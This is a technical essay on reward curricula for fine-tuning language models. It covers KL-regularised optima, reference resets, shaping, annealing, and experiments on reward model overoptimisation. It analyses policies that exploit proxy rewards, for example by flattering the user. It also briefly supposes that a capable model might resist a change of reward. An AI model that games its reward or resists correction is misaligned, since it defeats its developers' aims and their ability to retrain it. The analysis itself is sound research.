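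In a simple example, a prompt has two answers that are equally likely under the reference policy, one good and one that exploits a flaw in the proxy. The proxy gives the exploit 2 points and the good answer 1, while the true reward gives them 0 and 1. If we blend the rewards with weight t on the true one, the good answer's reward minus the exploit's is 2t − 1. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.5, the good answer's optimal probability is 0.12 at t = 0, 0.27 at t = 0.25, 0.50 at t = 0.5 and 0.88 at t = 1. With β = 0.05, it rises from 0.12 to 0.88 between t = 0.45 and t = 0.55, and with no penalty it jumps from 0 to 1 at t = 0.5.

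The good answer overtakes the exploit at t = 0.5, just as one minimum overtook another in the tilted well. This does no harm here because the optimal policy gives both answers some probability, and only their proportions change.

### Keeping the same reference policy

The formula for π* contains the current reward, the current β and the reference policy, but no earlier reward. If the reference policy stays fixed, earlier stages therefore don't affect the final optimum, and the hysteresis of the tilted well can't occur. In the example, the good answer has a probability of 0.12 after the proxy stage and 0.88 after the true-reward stage. The final probability would also be 0.88 without the proxy stage.

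Premise 1 is then easy to satisfy, because a developer can always connect two rewards by blending them. But it makes no difference to the endpoint, since an abrupt swap leads to the same optimum. This is a stronger guarantee than most continuation theorems provide, but it also means that the proxy stage can only make the optimum easier to find, not improve it. For instance, the proxy can provide a signal when the final reward is almost always zero.

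The reference policy still limits what any reward can achieve. An answer with zero reference probability also has zero probability in π*, whatever its reward, because the penalty for producing it would be infinite. An answer with a reference probability of one in a billion is possible, but if all the other answers have equal rewards, its reward must exceed theirs by about 20.7β for it to be as likely as all of them together. For β = 0.5, that is more than 10 points.

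### Resetting the reference policy

If the first stage uses reward r₁, and the second uses r₂ with the first stage's policy as its new reference, the two optima are

π₁(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r₁(y)/β)

π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) exp(r₂(y)/β) ∝ π_ref(y) exp((r₁(y) + r₂(y))/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The rewards of the two stages add up. After k stages with a reset before each new one, the policy is optimal for the sum of all k rewards, or equivalently for their average with a penalty weight of β/k.

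*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives this for a fixed reward, where k stages at weight β have the same optimum as one stage at β/k. Contrary to this prediction, resets reached a higher true reward than a lower β did in the paper's experiments.

When the reward changes, the sum includes the proxy. The table shows the probability of the good answer in the example with β = 0.5.

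| Stage completed | Fixed reference | Reset before each new stage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Proxy | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| First true-reward stage | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Second true-reward stage | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Third true-reward stage | 0.88 | 0.98 |

After one stage of each kind, both answers have collected a total of 2 points, so they are equally likely. A second true-reward stage raises the probability of the answer with the higher true reward to 0.88, the value a fixed reference gives after one true-reward stage. A third raises it further, because repeatedly resetting the reference weakens the penalty.

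Training on the true reward first and the proxy last would also give 0.50, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The policy still moves continuously if the rewards do, but it no longer moves towards the optimum of the last reward, which was the intended target in premise 3.

Extra true-reward stages can outweigh the proxy only between answers that the true reward scores differently. Suppose the true reward gives two answers the same score, but the proxy gave one of them an extra point for flattering the user. After the proxy stage, the flattering answer is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the other. With resets, that ratio persists through any number of true-reward stages, whereas with a fixed reference the two answers become equally likely again in the first true-reward stage.

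Resets also reverse premise 2, because it is better not to solve a misleading first stage completely. If the proxy stage in the example stops when the probability of the good answer has fallen to 0.27, a true-reward stage with a reset raises it to 0.73, compared with 0.50 when the proxy stage is solved completely.

In optimisation theory, this kind of update is called mirror descent. *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Neu, Gómez and Jonsson, 2017) compares it with dual averaging, which keeps the penalty term fixed and lowers its weight. If the reward never changes, the exact versions of both methods converge to the policy with the highest reward. The paper also cites guarantees for mirror descent when the reward changes arbitrarily between rounds, but these limit only the regret, which is the shortfall in total reward compared with the single policy that maximises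 the sum of the rewards over all rounds. A developer who cares only about the last reward therefore gets no assurance from low regret.

### Added rewards that leave the optimal policy in place

Some extra rewards don't change the optimal policy, so a developer can add or remove them at any stage. To describe them, we divide an episode into steps and write s for the state before a step and s′ for the state after it. In text generation, the state is the prompt and the tokens so far. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards.

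Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, assign a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state. For each move from s to s′ they add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. The first step of an episode adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which after discounting is γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The terms in Φ(s₁) cancel, as do all later ones if the potential is zero at the end of the episode. The total is −Φ(s₀), which no policy can influence because every policy starts from the same state.

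Suppose a robot earns a point for each step towards a door and loses nothing for stepping away. It can earn points forever by walking back and forth. If the points instead come from a potential that rises towards the door, and there is no discounting, the robot loses on the way back exactly what it gained. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in reward design to extra rewards that do not come from a potential, and give methods for building potentials from distances and subgoals.

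*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse. Any change to the reward other than adding a potential-based term or applying a positive linear transformation may lead to a suboptimal policy, unless we know more about the task.

Many learning algorithms keep Q-values, which estimate the total future reward after each action. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that lacks them but starts with the potential added to its Q-values. The potential therefore changes where learning starts but not its goal. Continuation also tries to get a good start from its first objective.

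Early proofs assumed that the potential of a state never changes, which would rule out a schedule. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) removed this assumption. Its added reward is γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t), where t and t′ are the times at which the learner enters the two states. The terms still cancel, because the learner loses the same value on leaving a state that it gained on entering. A developer can therefore change the potential throughout training and keep the same optimal policy at every stage, even if the potential is reset. Without discounting, as is usual for text, every answer to a prompt receives the same total from the potential, and this constant is absorbed into Z.

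Many common auxiliary rewards fail this test. A length penalty of c points per token subtracts c times an answer's length from its reward, so it favours short answers. Making the penalty potential-based would require adding all of it back at the end, which would defeat its purpose. If people really want short answers, the penalty belongs in the faithful objective and should stay there.

A format bonus can also make the optimal policy less accurate, even when the best answer is both correct and well formatted. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers follow the format, and 20% of those are correct, compared with 40% of the rest. With β = 1 and a reward of 2 for correctness, the optimal policy is correct 76% of the time. Adding a bonus of 3 for following the format reduces this to 66%, because the bonus shifts probability toward formatted answers, which are wrong more often.

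Ackermann and colleagues used similar proportions on grade-school mathematics problems, with up to 2 points for correctness and up to 3 for format. They found that training a half-billion-parameter model without regularisation put too much emphasis on format, and the model's accuracy was 52.1%. Penalising large gradients raised accuracy to 56.2% and slightly lowered the format score.

Other changes only redistribute the reward within an answer. In *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, Zhang (2025) divides an answer into words, phrases or sentences and gives each unit a share of the reward model's score. Each share is a Shapley value, a game-theory measure of how much adding the unit to a group of other units raises the score on average. The shares add up to the original score for every complete answer, so the optimal policy does not change. A developer could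 move gradually from these detailed rewards to a single score at the end of the answer without affecting the optimum.

Spreading rewards over time can change the optimal policy when the reward at one step depends on later steps. In *DreamSmooth*, Lee, Abbeel and Lee (2023) spread rare rewards over neighbouring time steps so that a learned model could predict them more easily. They proved that spreading each reward only over later steps preserves the optimal policy, if the state includes enough history. The proof doesn't cover Gaussian smoothing, which also moves rewards to earlier steps and so makes the reward at a step depend on what the policy will do next. Gaussian smoothing still gave the best results on most of their tasks, but it did worse than no smoothing on the game Crafter.

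### Annealing the penalty

The KL penalty itself changes the optimum, since π* usually gives some probability to answers that do not have the highest reward. Lowering β reduces this bias. To bound it, compare π* with a policy that always gives the best answer, y_best. The second policy earns r(y_best) and pays a penalty of β log(1/π_ref(y_best)). As π* has the highest value of the whole objective, its expected reward can't be lower than the best reward by more than

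β log(1/π_ref(y_best))

This bound goes to zero as β does, as long as the reference policy gives the best answer nonzero probability. The homotopy that lowers β therefore has a unique, continuous path, which ends at the highest reward among the answers to which the reference policy gives nonzero probability.

*Entropy Annealing for Policy Mirror Descent in Continuous Time and Space* (Sethi, Šiška and Zhang, 2024) proves that a gradient method can follow such a path in a much harder setting, where a controller steers a randomly moving system until it leaves a bounded region. The paper splits the error into the bias from the penalty and the optimisation error, which is the distance from the optimum of the penalised problem. A larger penalty weight speeds up optimisation but increases the bias, so the schedule has to balance the two.

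With finitely many actions, a weight of 1/(s + 1) after training time s makes the total error fall in proportion to 1/s. For more general sets of actions, under further conditions, a weight of 1/√(s + 1) gives an error of order 1/√s, apart from a logarithmic factor. A constant weight chosen for a known training time does equally well in the first case and better in the second. In these theorems, the benefit of annealing is not having to decide in advance how long to train.

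The theorems assume exact gradients, random movement in every direction, and a reference distribution that covers the possible actions well enough. They also assume that the algorithm can adjust the policy separately for each state-action pair. Dong (2026), in *Randomized Optimal Switching Problem and Related Mirror Descent Flow*, extends the approach to problems such as when to switch a power plant between operating modes. The bias for penalty weight λ is of order λ log(1/λ), and annealing with λ = 1/√(1 + s) gives an error of order log(s)/√s. In both papers only the penalty changes, not the underlying costs, so neither result covers a change from one reward to another.

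Exploration can also interfere with the schedule when a learner doesn't know its environment. Neu and colleagues tested several methods on a grid with rewards of 5, 50 and 200, where the largest was the farthest from the starting points. All the methods performed poorly with a strong penalty and settled too early on the reward of 50 with a very weak one. They sometimes found the best path at intermediate strengths, except for one method that kept both the reference policy and the penalty weight fixed and never found it.

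### Annealing the discount factor

Chen and Agazzi (2021), in *A Homotopic Approach to Policy Gradients for Linear Quadratic Regulators*, prove a result that covers every step of the argument, from an easy first stage to the faithful objective. The linear quadratic regulator is a standard control problem in which the next state is linear in the current state and action, and the cost is quadratic in both. They gradually raise the discount factor γ from 0, where only the immediate cost matters, to 1, where all future costs count equally.

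The policy is a weighted sum of fixed functions of the state, and training adjusts the weights. At γ = 0 the cost is a convex quadratic function of the weights, so gradient descent finds the best policy from any starting point. That policy is to do nothing, since any action adds to the immediate cost and its benefits come later, when they no longer count. Chen and Agazzi show that the optimal weights are unique and change continuously with γ, and that gradient descent converges to them from any starting point close enough. If γ increases in small enough steps, each optimum is therefore close enough to the next for gradient descent to reach it.

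The paper also gives an example in which descent at a fixed discount factor gets stuck. The policy has two weights, one for the state itself and one for a function with narrow spikes. Almost all the starting states are at two points, which the policy sends exactly to the tips of two spikes. From one tip, at 1.5, the next state is −0.55, but from just beside the spike it would be −0.75, which has a higher cost. Any small change in the weights makes at least one of the two points miss its tip, so the current weights are a local minimum, although setting both to zero would be optimal. The homotopy avoids this local minimum because it first brings the weights to zero.

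The proof requires the fixed functions to be linearly independent and able to represent the optimal policy for every γ. It also assumes a known model of the system, starting states that cover the whole space, and infinitely small gradient steps. It gives no formula for how much γ can increase at a time. Chen and Agazzi warn that the optimal policy may not change continuously with γ in harder tasks such as chess or Go. Their theorem covers some two-layer networks in which only the last layer is trained, but they leave open whether it holds when every layer is trained.

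### From policies to network parameters

The exact results above treat the policy's probabilities as the variables to optimize. For tasks with several steps, Neu and colleagues instead optimize over how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. The average reward and the constraints are linear in these frequencies, and the penalty is convex, so again there are no poor local optima. Algorithms that take shortcuts can lose this structure. Neu and colleagues believe that the popular algorithm A3C doesn't converge, partly because its objective changes at every iteration.

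Training a neural network adjusts its parameters instead, and the objective is not concave in those. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the network's output unchanged, so many parameter settings give the same optimal policy. If the objective were concave, averaging two of these settings would also give an optimal policy, but it usually gives a different and worse one. Sethi and colleagues point out that convexity fails even in a problem with one state, when the policy computes probabilities from the exponentials of adjustable scores.

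The order of the stages can matter again in a network with a single parameter x. Suppose the network gives answers A, B and C the scores x, 0 and −x, and each answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. The reference policy is uniform and β = 0.1. The proxy rewards for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the true rewards are 1, 0 and 2. After the proxy stage, x is exactly 10, which matches the formula for π*, and A has nearly all the probability.

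We now switch to the true reward and keep the reference policy fixed. The exact optimum gives nearly all the probability to C, but gradient ascent stays near x = 10. To reach C, x would have to fall below zero, and the network would first shift probability from A to B, which has a lower reward. Along this path, the objective falls from 0.89 at x = 10 to 0.81 near x = 1.3, then rises to about 1.89 once C dominates. If training had started at x = 0 with the true reward, it would have moved directly to C. Blending the rewards gradually doesn't help, because A's reward stays one point above B's throughout.

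A large network has far more freedom than this and might be able to move probability directly from A to C. But even if each answer had its own adjustable score, the slope with respect to C's score would be proportional to C's probability, which is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ after the proxy stage. Training would need to sample about 500 million answers, on average, to produce C once.

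## What experiments show about staged rewards

Premise 4 is that training keeps the policy near the optimum as the reward changes. The formula for the optimal policy doesn't describe how training finds it. In practice, a model learns only from the answers it produces, so if an early stage makes good answers very rare, the policy can stay where it is when a later reward moves the optimum.

### Learning from sampled answers

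Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a reward function scores each one. The update raises the probability of answers that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the others. If every answer in the group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

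In the example with a good answer and an exploit, the good answer has a probability of 0.12 after a proxy stage with β = 0.5. A batch of 16 answers then contains at least one good answer 87% of the time, so training can compare it with the exploit as soon as the true reward takes over. With β = 0.1, the good answer's probability after the proxy stage is about 0.00005, and only about 0.07% of batches contain one. Training would take about 1,400 batches on average to reach the first useful comparison. The KL penalty doesn't help if it is part of each answer's score, because 16 identical answers receive the same penalty.

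Larger batches reduce the noise, but even the exact gradient is tiny. Let p be the probability of the good answer, u the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and t the weight on the true reward. The slope of the objective with respect to u is

p(1 − p)(2t − 1 − βu)

At the end of the proxy stage u = −1/β, so the last factor is 2t when the next stage begins. If we switch abruptly to the true reward, the slope is 0.21 with β = 0.5 and 0.00009 with β = 0.1, which is about 2,300 times smaller. A gradual blend makes the start even slower, since the slope at t = 0.1 is a tenth as large. Small steps keep the search close to the path in classical continuation, but here they reduce the slope towards the good answer when that answer is rarest. Stopping the proxy stage early or using a larger β would help more.

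Researchers often monitor this problem through the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability across answers. A policy that gives two answers equal probability has an entropy of 0.69 nats. The proxy stage reduces this to 0.37 with β = 0.5 and to 0.0005 with β = 0.1. A policy with almost no entropy keeps producing the same answers under any reward.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured how rare an answer can be before training fails to find it. They rewarded models only for producing one exact film quotation and estimated its probability from 10,000 samples before and after training.

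| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The largest model did worst because it never produced the quotation at all. Even Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for the first 40 steps.

A reward with partial credit can get around this. When Clay and colleagues scored each answer by its edit distance from the quotation, Qwen3-1.7B learned to produce the exact words nearly half the time. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single competition problem. A reward for the correct final answer raised its success rate from 4% to 10%, while a reward that also gave credit for five intermediate results raised it to 92%. The designers of that second reward already knew the solution, so the experiment shows that partial credit can work, but not that good partial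 credit is easy to design.

Partial credit can also hurt performance. Clay and colleagues used supervised examples to train one version of the model to produce the quotation often. That version then produced fewer exact matches when trained on edit distance than when rewarded only for exact matches, probably because a near miss earns almost full credit under edit distance. This suggests using partial credit until complete successes appear, and then rewarding only those.

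### Partial credit before pass or fail

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tried this order on programming puzzles. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented new puzzles and a new text format for the factories, so that no model could have seen the solutions before. In the HAS family of puzzles, the factory has to accept tapes that contain a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

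Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, was trained on 742 of these puzzles and tested on 100 others. Before training, the model failed to solve the puzzles even with 128 attempts at each. Each training step used 48 puzzles and 16 answers per puzzle.

Sun and colleagues found that training made no progress when the reward was pass or fail. When the reward was the fraction of test cases a program passed, the score rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. They then switched the partly trained model to the pass-or-fail reward. The share of programs passing every test stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly, and the model ended up solving nearly all the test puzzles.

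The long wait makes sense given how rarely the model succeeds at first. Each step produces 768 programs, so at a success rate of 0.01%, a complete solution appears about once every 13 steps. That is enough for learning to start, and each success makes the next one slightly more likely.

Extra training can't explain the result, and few experiments on staged rewards isolate the effect of order this well. These runs had no KL penalty, so the update is zero when every program fails, and more steps of pass-or-fail training would have left the original model unchanged. For the same reason, reversing the order would have been equivalent to training on partial credit alone, which had levelled off.

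In another test, Sun and colleagues kept the number of stages the same and changed their content. The model practised first on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty and size (560 and 535 training puzzles), and finally on HAS. It mastered HAS after the family about matching patterns, but not after the one about treating colours as binary digits. This experiment staged the tasks and not the reward, but it shows that a stage has to teach something the next one needs.

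The recipe did not work on a harder family called PREPEND, where the partial-credit score rose a little and levelled off, and the model never solved a puzzle completely. On the pattern-matching family, where the untrained model occasionally succeeded, 100 steps of training on partial credit made later training faster and steadier. The model also improved with pass-or-fail training from the start, but slowly and with setbacks.

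DELTA is also a favourable case for staging, because a program that passes every test gets the highest possible score under both the proxy and the final reward. The two rewards therefore share an optimum, and the model has nothing to unlearn. Training did not follow a moving optimum, which premise 4 requires. The switch was abrupt, and for 450 steps the policy was far from the best one for the new reward. The early stage only had to produce a policy that sometimes succeeded, much as a blurred minimum only has to fall in the right basin.

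### Four rounds of RLHF

A policy can learn to exploit errors in a learned reward model during an early stage. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied what happens when developers then correct the reward and continue training.

Wolf and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model marked the better answer in each pair. They trained a much smaller reward model, with 70 million parameters in most runs, on these comparisons. They then trained the policy, a language model with 410 million parameters, against the small reward model for 6,000 steps. They used the gold model's scores to check whether the policy had really improved. They repeated every configuration with eight random seeds, except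 one that they could run with only four.

They compared three ways to start the policy in each new round:

- restart from the original supervised model
- continue with the policy from the previous round
- average the network weights from the beginning and end of the previous round.

Restarting the policy was the most robust method. It worked best when each new reward model was trained on comparisons from all rounds so far. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats of KL divergence from the supervised model. By the fourth round, restarted policies still had positive gold scores at that distance. Most methods improved little after the third round.

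The continued policies overoptimised in the first two rounds and didn't recover, with an average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth. Restarted policies, whose reward models selected comparisons in the same way, improved in every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the difference to the loss of entropy during prolonged training. Policies with averaged weights improved steadily on average, but seeds that had overoptimised badly didn't recover, and the method still did worse than restarting. It did much better with a reward model of 160 million parameters, and Wolf and colleagues think it might catch up with restarting after more rounds.

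The continued policies seem to have failed because training couldn't get near the optimum, which is a failure of premise 4, rather than because of the algebra of reference resets. Each continued policy also took its new starting point as its reference, so its exact optimum after several rounds is the optimum for the average of all the reward models so far. When Wolf and colleagues used this average directly as the reward, it did about as well as the newest reward model alone. The average therefore appears to be a reasonable objective, although the reward models in the two experiments weren't identical, because each learned from the answers of its own policies.

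The penalty was also very weak. With β = 0.0001, a divergence of 200 nats lowers the reward by only 0.02 points, so almost nothing kept the policies from drifting. A stronger penalty would have preserved more entropy, and continued policies might then have done better.

Extra training can't explain the restarted policies' advantage, because by the end of the last round they had trained for 6,000 steps and the continued policies had trained for 24,000. But this difference makes it harder to tell why the continued policies failed. The errors of the early reward models may have trapped them, or they may have trained for too many steps. Training a policy on the final reward model alone for 24,000 steps would help separate these explanations.

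Restarting the policy from the same place each round isn't continuation, because it discards the previous solution. Earlier rounds still supply data for the next reward model, including answers that exploited previous reward models, so the objective improves from round to round. But no policy can build on what an earlier one learned, which Wolf and colleagues see as a limit on the possible gains.

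### Comparing schedules

Wolf and colleagues varied the starting point of each stage. Other experiments vary how the objective changes, but their controls often don't rule out other explanations.

Ackermann and colleagues, whose reference resets did better than a lower β with the same exact optimum, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. As judged by a large gold reward model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with resets beat human-written summaries 78% of the time, compared with 62% for a tuned constant penalty. A 1.5-billion-parameter model from another family scored 82% with either method. On general instructions, resets were slightly better than a constant penalty at one model size and worse at two. The largest model scored 49% with resets and 53% with a constant penalty.

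Ackermann and colleagues observed that the gradient spikes after each reset and shrinks only once the reward has stopped rising. The reward model then also becomes more accurate on the policy's answers. To benefit from this, each stage has to continue well past the point where the reward levels off, so resets need many more gradient steps. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of resets from that of extra training. It also doesn't test the order of rewards, because the reward never changed. Unlike Wolf and colleagues' continued policies, the policies with resets kept improving from stage to stage, perhaps because the penalty was strong enough and the first stage did less damage.

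In robotics, an agent penalised for effort from the start may stand still to avoid the penalty and never learn the task. In *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026) first trained agents on the task alone, then added penalties for things like jerky movement. They compared an instant switch with linear and cosine transitions over 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 steps. All did about equally well, though longer transitions did slightly better. The timing of the switch also mattered little, as long as the agent had already learned the task.

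The staged agents usually did better than agents trained on the full reward throughout. Staging raised the success rate from 62% to 98% in four manipulation tasks with a modest weight on the penalties, and from 52% to 66% in a navigation task. It didn't add training steps, because both phases take place within a single run, so the staged agents spent fewer steps on the full reward. This is good evidence that training on the task first helps, although Freitag and colleagues didn't test the opposite order. With a very large weight on the penalties, all the agents failed at the manipulation tasks. Freitag and colleagues also cite a three-stage reward curriculum for autonomous trucks that was largely ineffective.

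Unlike most language models in training, these robots store their past experience, with the task reward and the penalties recorded separately, and recalculate the total whenever the weights change. An agent can therefore learn from actions that its current policy no longer takes, which removes part of the sampling problem. When Freitag and colleagues reset the agent's networks at the switch but kept the stored experience, training became unstable for a while and then reached a similar final performance. They tested this in only two environments with two seeds each, but it agrees with the result for restarted RLHF policies, where the data was also the useful thing to carry over from one stage to the next.

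Another way to stage a reward is to add criteria during training. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write short fiction, using a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. They started with one criterion, such as a clear plot, and added another every 100 steps. The newest criterion had half the total weight, and the earlier ones shared the rest. The researchers chose the 100-step interval by training models on one criterion at a time. Success on that criterion kept rising, but overall story quality peaked near step 100 and then declined. This supports the earlier conclusion that it is better not to solve a misleading first stage completely.

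The table compares the curriculum with using all the criteria from the start. The judge either gave each story an absolute score or compared stories in pairs. Win rates are measured against the untrained model.

| Training | FictionBench win rate | Creative Writing win rate | LechMazur score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores, all criteria at once | 57.5% | 61.1% | 80.3 |
| Absolute scores, curriculum | 55.7% | 61.4% | 79.6 |
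| Pairwise, all criteria at once | 69.6% | 68.2% | 82.0 |
| Pairwise, curriculum | 73.9% | 69.3% | 80.9 |
| Pairwise, three random orders | 73.9–81.0% | 51.4–72.1% | 80.2–80.9 |

On FictionBench, pairwise judging made a much bigger difference than the curriculum. The curriculum's gain of 4.3 points is also uncertain, because each win rate is based on 280 judgements and has a standard error of nearly 3 points. The curriculum had almost no advantage on the two other tests, although it was far ahead in Motwani and colleagues' Elo ratings on Creative Writing, by 1577 to 1195. Its benefit was clearer on health questions, where, with absolute scores, it raised the improvement over the untrained model from 8.3% to 13.4%.

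Extra training doesn't account for the whole effect. On FictionBench, the model with absolute scores and a fixed rubric levelled off early, at a win rate between 55% and 65%, while the full method reached about 75% by step 1,300. But the two differ in the type of judging as well as the schedule. The random sequences did as well as the chosen one on FictionBench, so no particular order seems to be necessary. Changing the criteria may help simply because the policy has less time to exploit any one of them. Consistent with this, entropy ended at 93% of its initial value with the full method and at 73% with absolute scores and a fixed rubric.

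Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Outside the Policy*, used a reward that changes continuously. For each mathematics problem, their model wrote some answers in the usual way and another after seeing a worked example of a different problem. If this extra answer was correct, it replaced one of the ordinary answers, which helps when the model rarely solves a problem unaided. In one variant, a correct extra answer also earned a bonus that fell linearly to zero over training. The method beat GRPO by up to 4.1 points on average. Huang and colleagues also trained a baseline with twice as many ordinary answers to check whether more sampling alone would work as well. Only one of their two main variants has the bonus, so comparing them tests the bonus as a whole and not its gradual decline.

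Staging can also involve two models. To train a small model (1.7 billion parameters) on mathematics, Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, first trained a teacher with 8 billion parameters on the sparse pass-or-fail reward. The small model then learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every token, which is a much denser signal. After that, they could train the small model on the pass-or-fail reward too.

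After the first two of these steps, the small model solved 79.3% of the problems in a standard test, compared with 75.9% when it trained directly on the pass-or-fail reward. It solved only 71.5% when its teacher had not been trained on that reward, so copying a larger model was not enough. Sang and colleagues also found that the small model should train on the teacher's answers before getting feedback on its own answers, because skipping the first stage lowered the result by 1.7 points. Their explanation is that an unprepared small model rarely samples the tokens to which the teacher gives high probability.

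The test of the final step used half of the problems, which had been held back from earlier training. Pass-or-fail training on these new problems raised the score from 75.4% to 78.5%, while the same number of updates on problems the model had already seen raised it only to 75.7%. This control shows that most of the gain came from the new problems rather than the extra updates, but it doesn't test a different order of rewards. The direct method also needs no teacher, so it takes much less computation. And because the stages are split between two models, the experiment doesn't follow a single policy from one reward to the next.

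### Whether later training removes earlier behaviour

An early reward can do lasting damage by making good answers so rare that later training doesn't find them. Clay and colleagues came close to testing this with the competition problem. They used supervised training to suppress the correct answer until the model never gave it in 128 attempts, then applied the partial-credit reward that had raised the ordinary model's success rate to 92%. The suppressed model relearned many of the intermediate steps, and its average reward rose to about 0.6, but it still never reached the correct answer. The suppression came from supervised training rather than a flawed reward, so the experiment shows how hard such damage is to repair, but not how often flawed rewards cause it.

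Supervised examples can make a missing answer available. Qwen3-8B never produced the film quotation on its own, but it did so 43% of the time after Clay and colleagues included the quotation in supervised training. Reinforcement learning then raised this to 100%. They applied this method to the ordinary model, not to one in which they had suppressed the quotation. The method also requires someone who knows which answer is missing and can write it down.

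A bad habit can also survive because the later reward doesn't discourage it. In the earlier example, a proxy stage left a flattering answer 7.4 times as likely as an equally good plain one. Suppose there is also a wrong answer, as likely as the plain one. The true reward gives 1 point to each correct answer and 0 to the wrong one. Without a KL penalty, training on this reward makes the flattering answer even more likely relative to the plain one.

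We can see why by giving each answer its own adjustable score, as in the last section, and following the exact gradient. Each correct answer's score rises at a rate proportional to its current probability, because the model samples likelier answers more often and so reinforces them more often. The flattering answer is already likelier than the plain one, so its lead grows. By the time the wrong answer's probability has fallen to 1%, the flattering answer is about 23 times as likely as the plain one. The later reward strengthens a habit left by the earlier one, even though the later reward contains no error. A KL penalty with a fixed reference would work against this, but many recent training runs, including those on DELTA, leave it out.

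The choice of prompts also affects what later training can change. Clay and colleagues trained a model with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 86% to about 32%, while its scores for general knowledge and instruction following fell by only 2 or 3 points. When the prompts covered many subjects, performance collapsed on all three tests. If corrective training also mainly affects the tasks it covers, a stage that uses a narrow set of prompts will probably leave an earlier flaw in place on other tasks.

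Wolf and colleagues' experiment comes closest to directly testing whether early damage persists, and its result is discouraging for policies that simply continue training. But averaging weights partly succeeded, especially with a better reward model, which suggests that some early damage is reversible. A capable model might also resist a change of reward, which has no counterpart in classical continuation.

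None of these experiments teaches a model a specific bad habit with a flawed reward, corrects the reward, and then measures how much of the habit remains. Such a test would need at least two controls: a model trained for just as long on the corrected reward alone, and one that restarts from the supervised model when the reward changes. It would also need to measure how often the model still produces the better answer at the switch. If that answer has almost disappeared, a failure to recover might be due more to how rarely it is sampled than to the habit itself.

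## When the final reward is still a proxy

Premise 5 is that the last reward is the faithful objective. Classical smoothing satisfies this by construction. As with the σ-nice functions, blurring at width s changes the objective by at most Ls, where L is the objective's steepest slope. The faithful objective's value at the blurred function's minimiser is therefore at most 2Ls above its true minimum, and this gap vanishes as s goes to zero.

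A reward model's error has no such limit. If the error were at most ε on every answer, the answer with the highest score would have a true reward within 2ε of the best possible. But *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) found that in many realistic cases the proxy and true rewards can differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations. Longer training doesn't reduce this error, because it only moves the policy closer to the answers the reward model scores highest.

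The best policy may then lie partway along the path. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a prompt that has three possible answers. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times a spurious score. If we set the spurious score to 1 for the third answer and 0 for the others, the proxy rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The table shows how the optimal policy changes as the weight β of the KL penalty falls.

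| β | Probability of third answer | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| limit as β → 0 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Lowering β moves the policy along the unique, continuous path described earlier to the answer with the highest proxy reward, which is the worst of the three. This happens even though the first four premises hold and the proxy has a correlation of 0.82 with true quality under the reference policy.

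### The overoptimisation law

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurements of this rise and fall. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard in place of human judges, and trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on its preferences. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. With reinforcement learning, the gold score relative to the start followed

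R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each setting. The slope of this curve is a − b log d − b, which is zero at

d = exp(a/b − 1)

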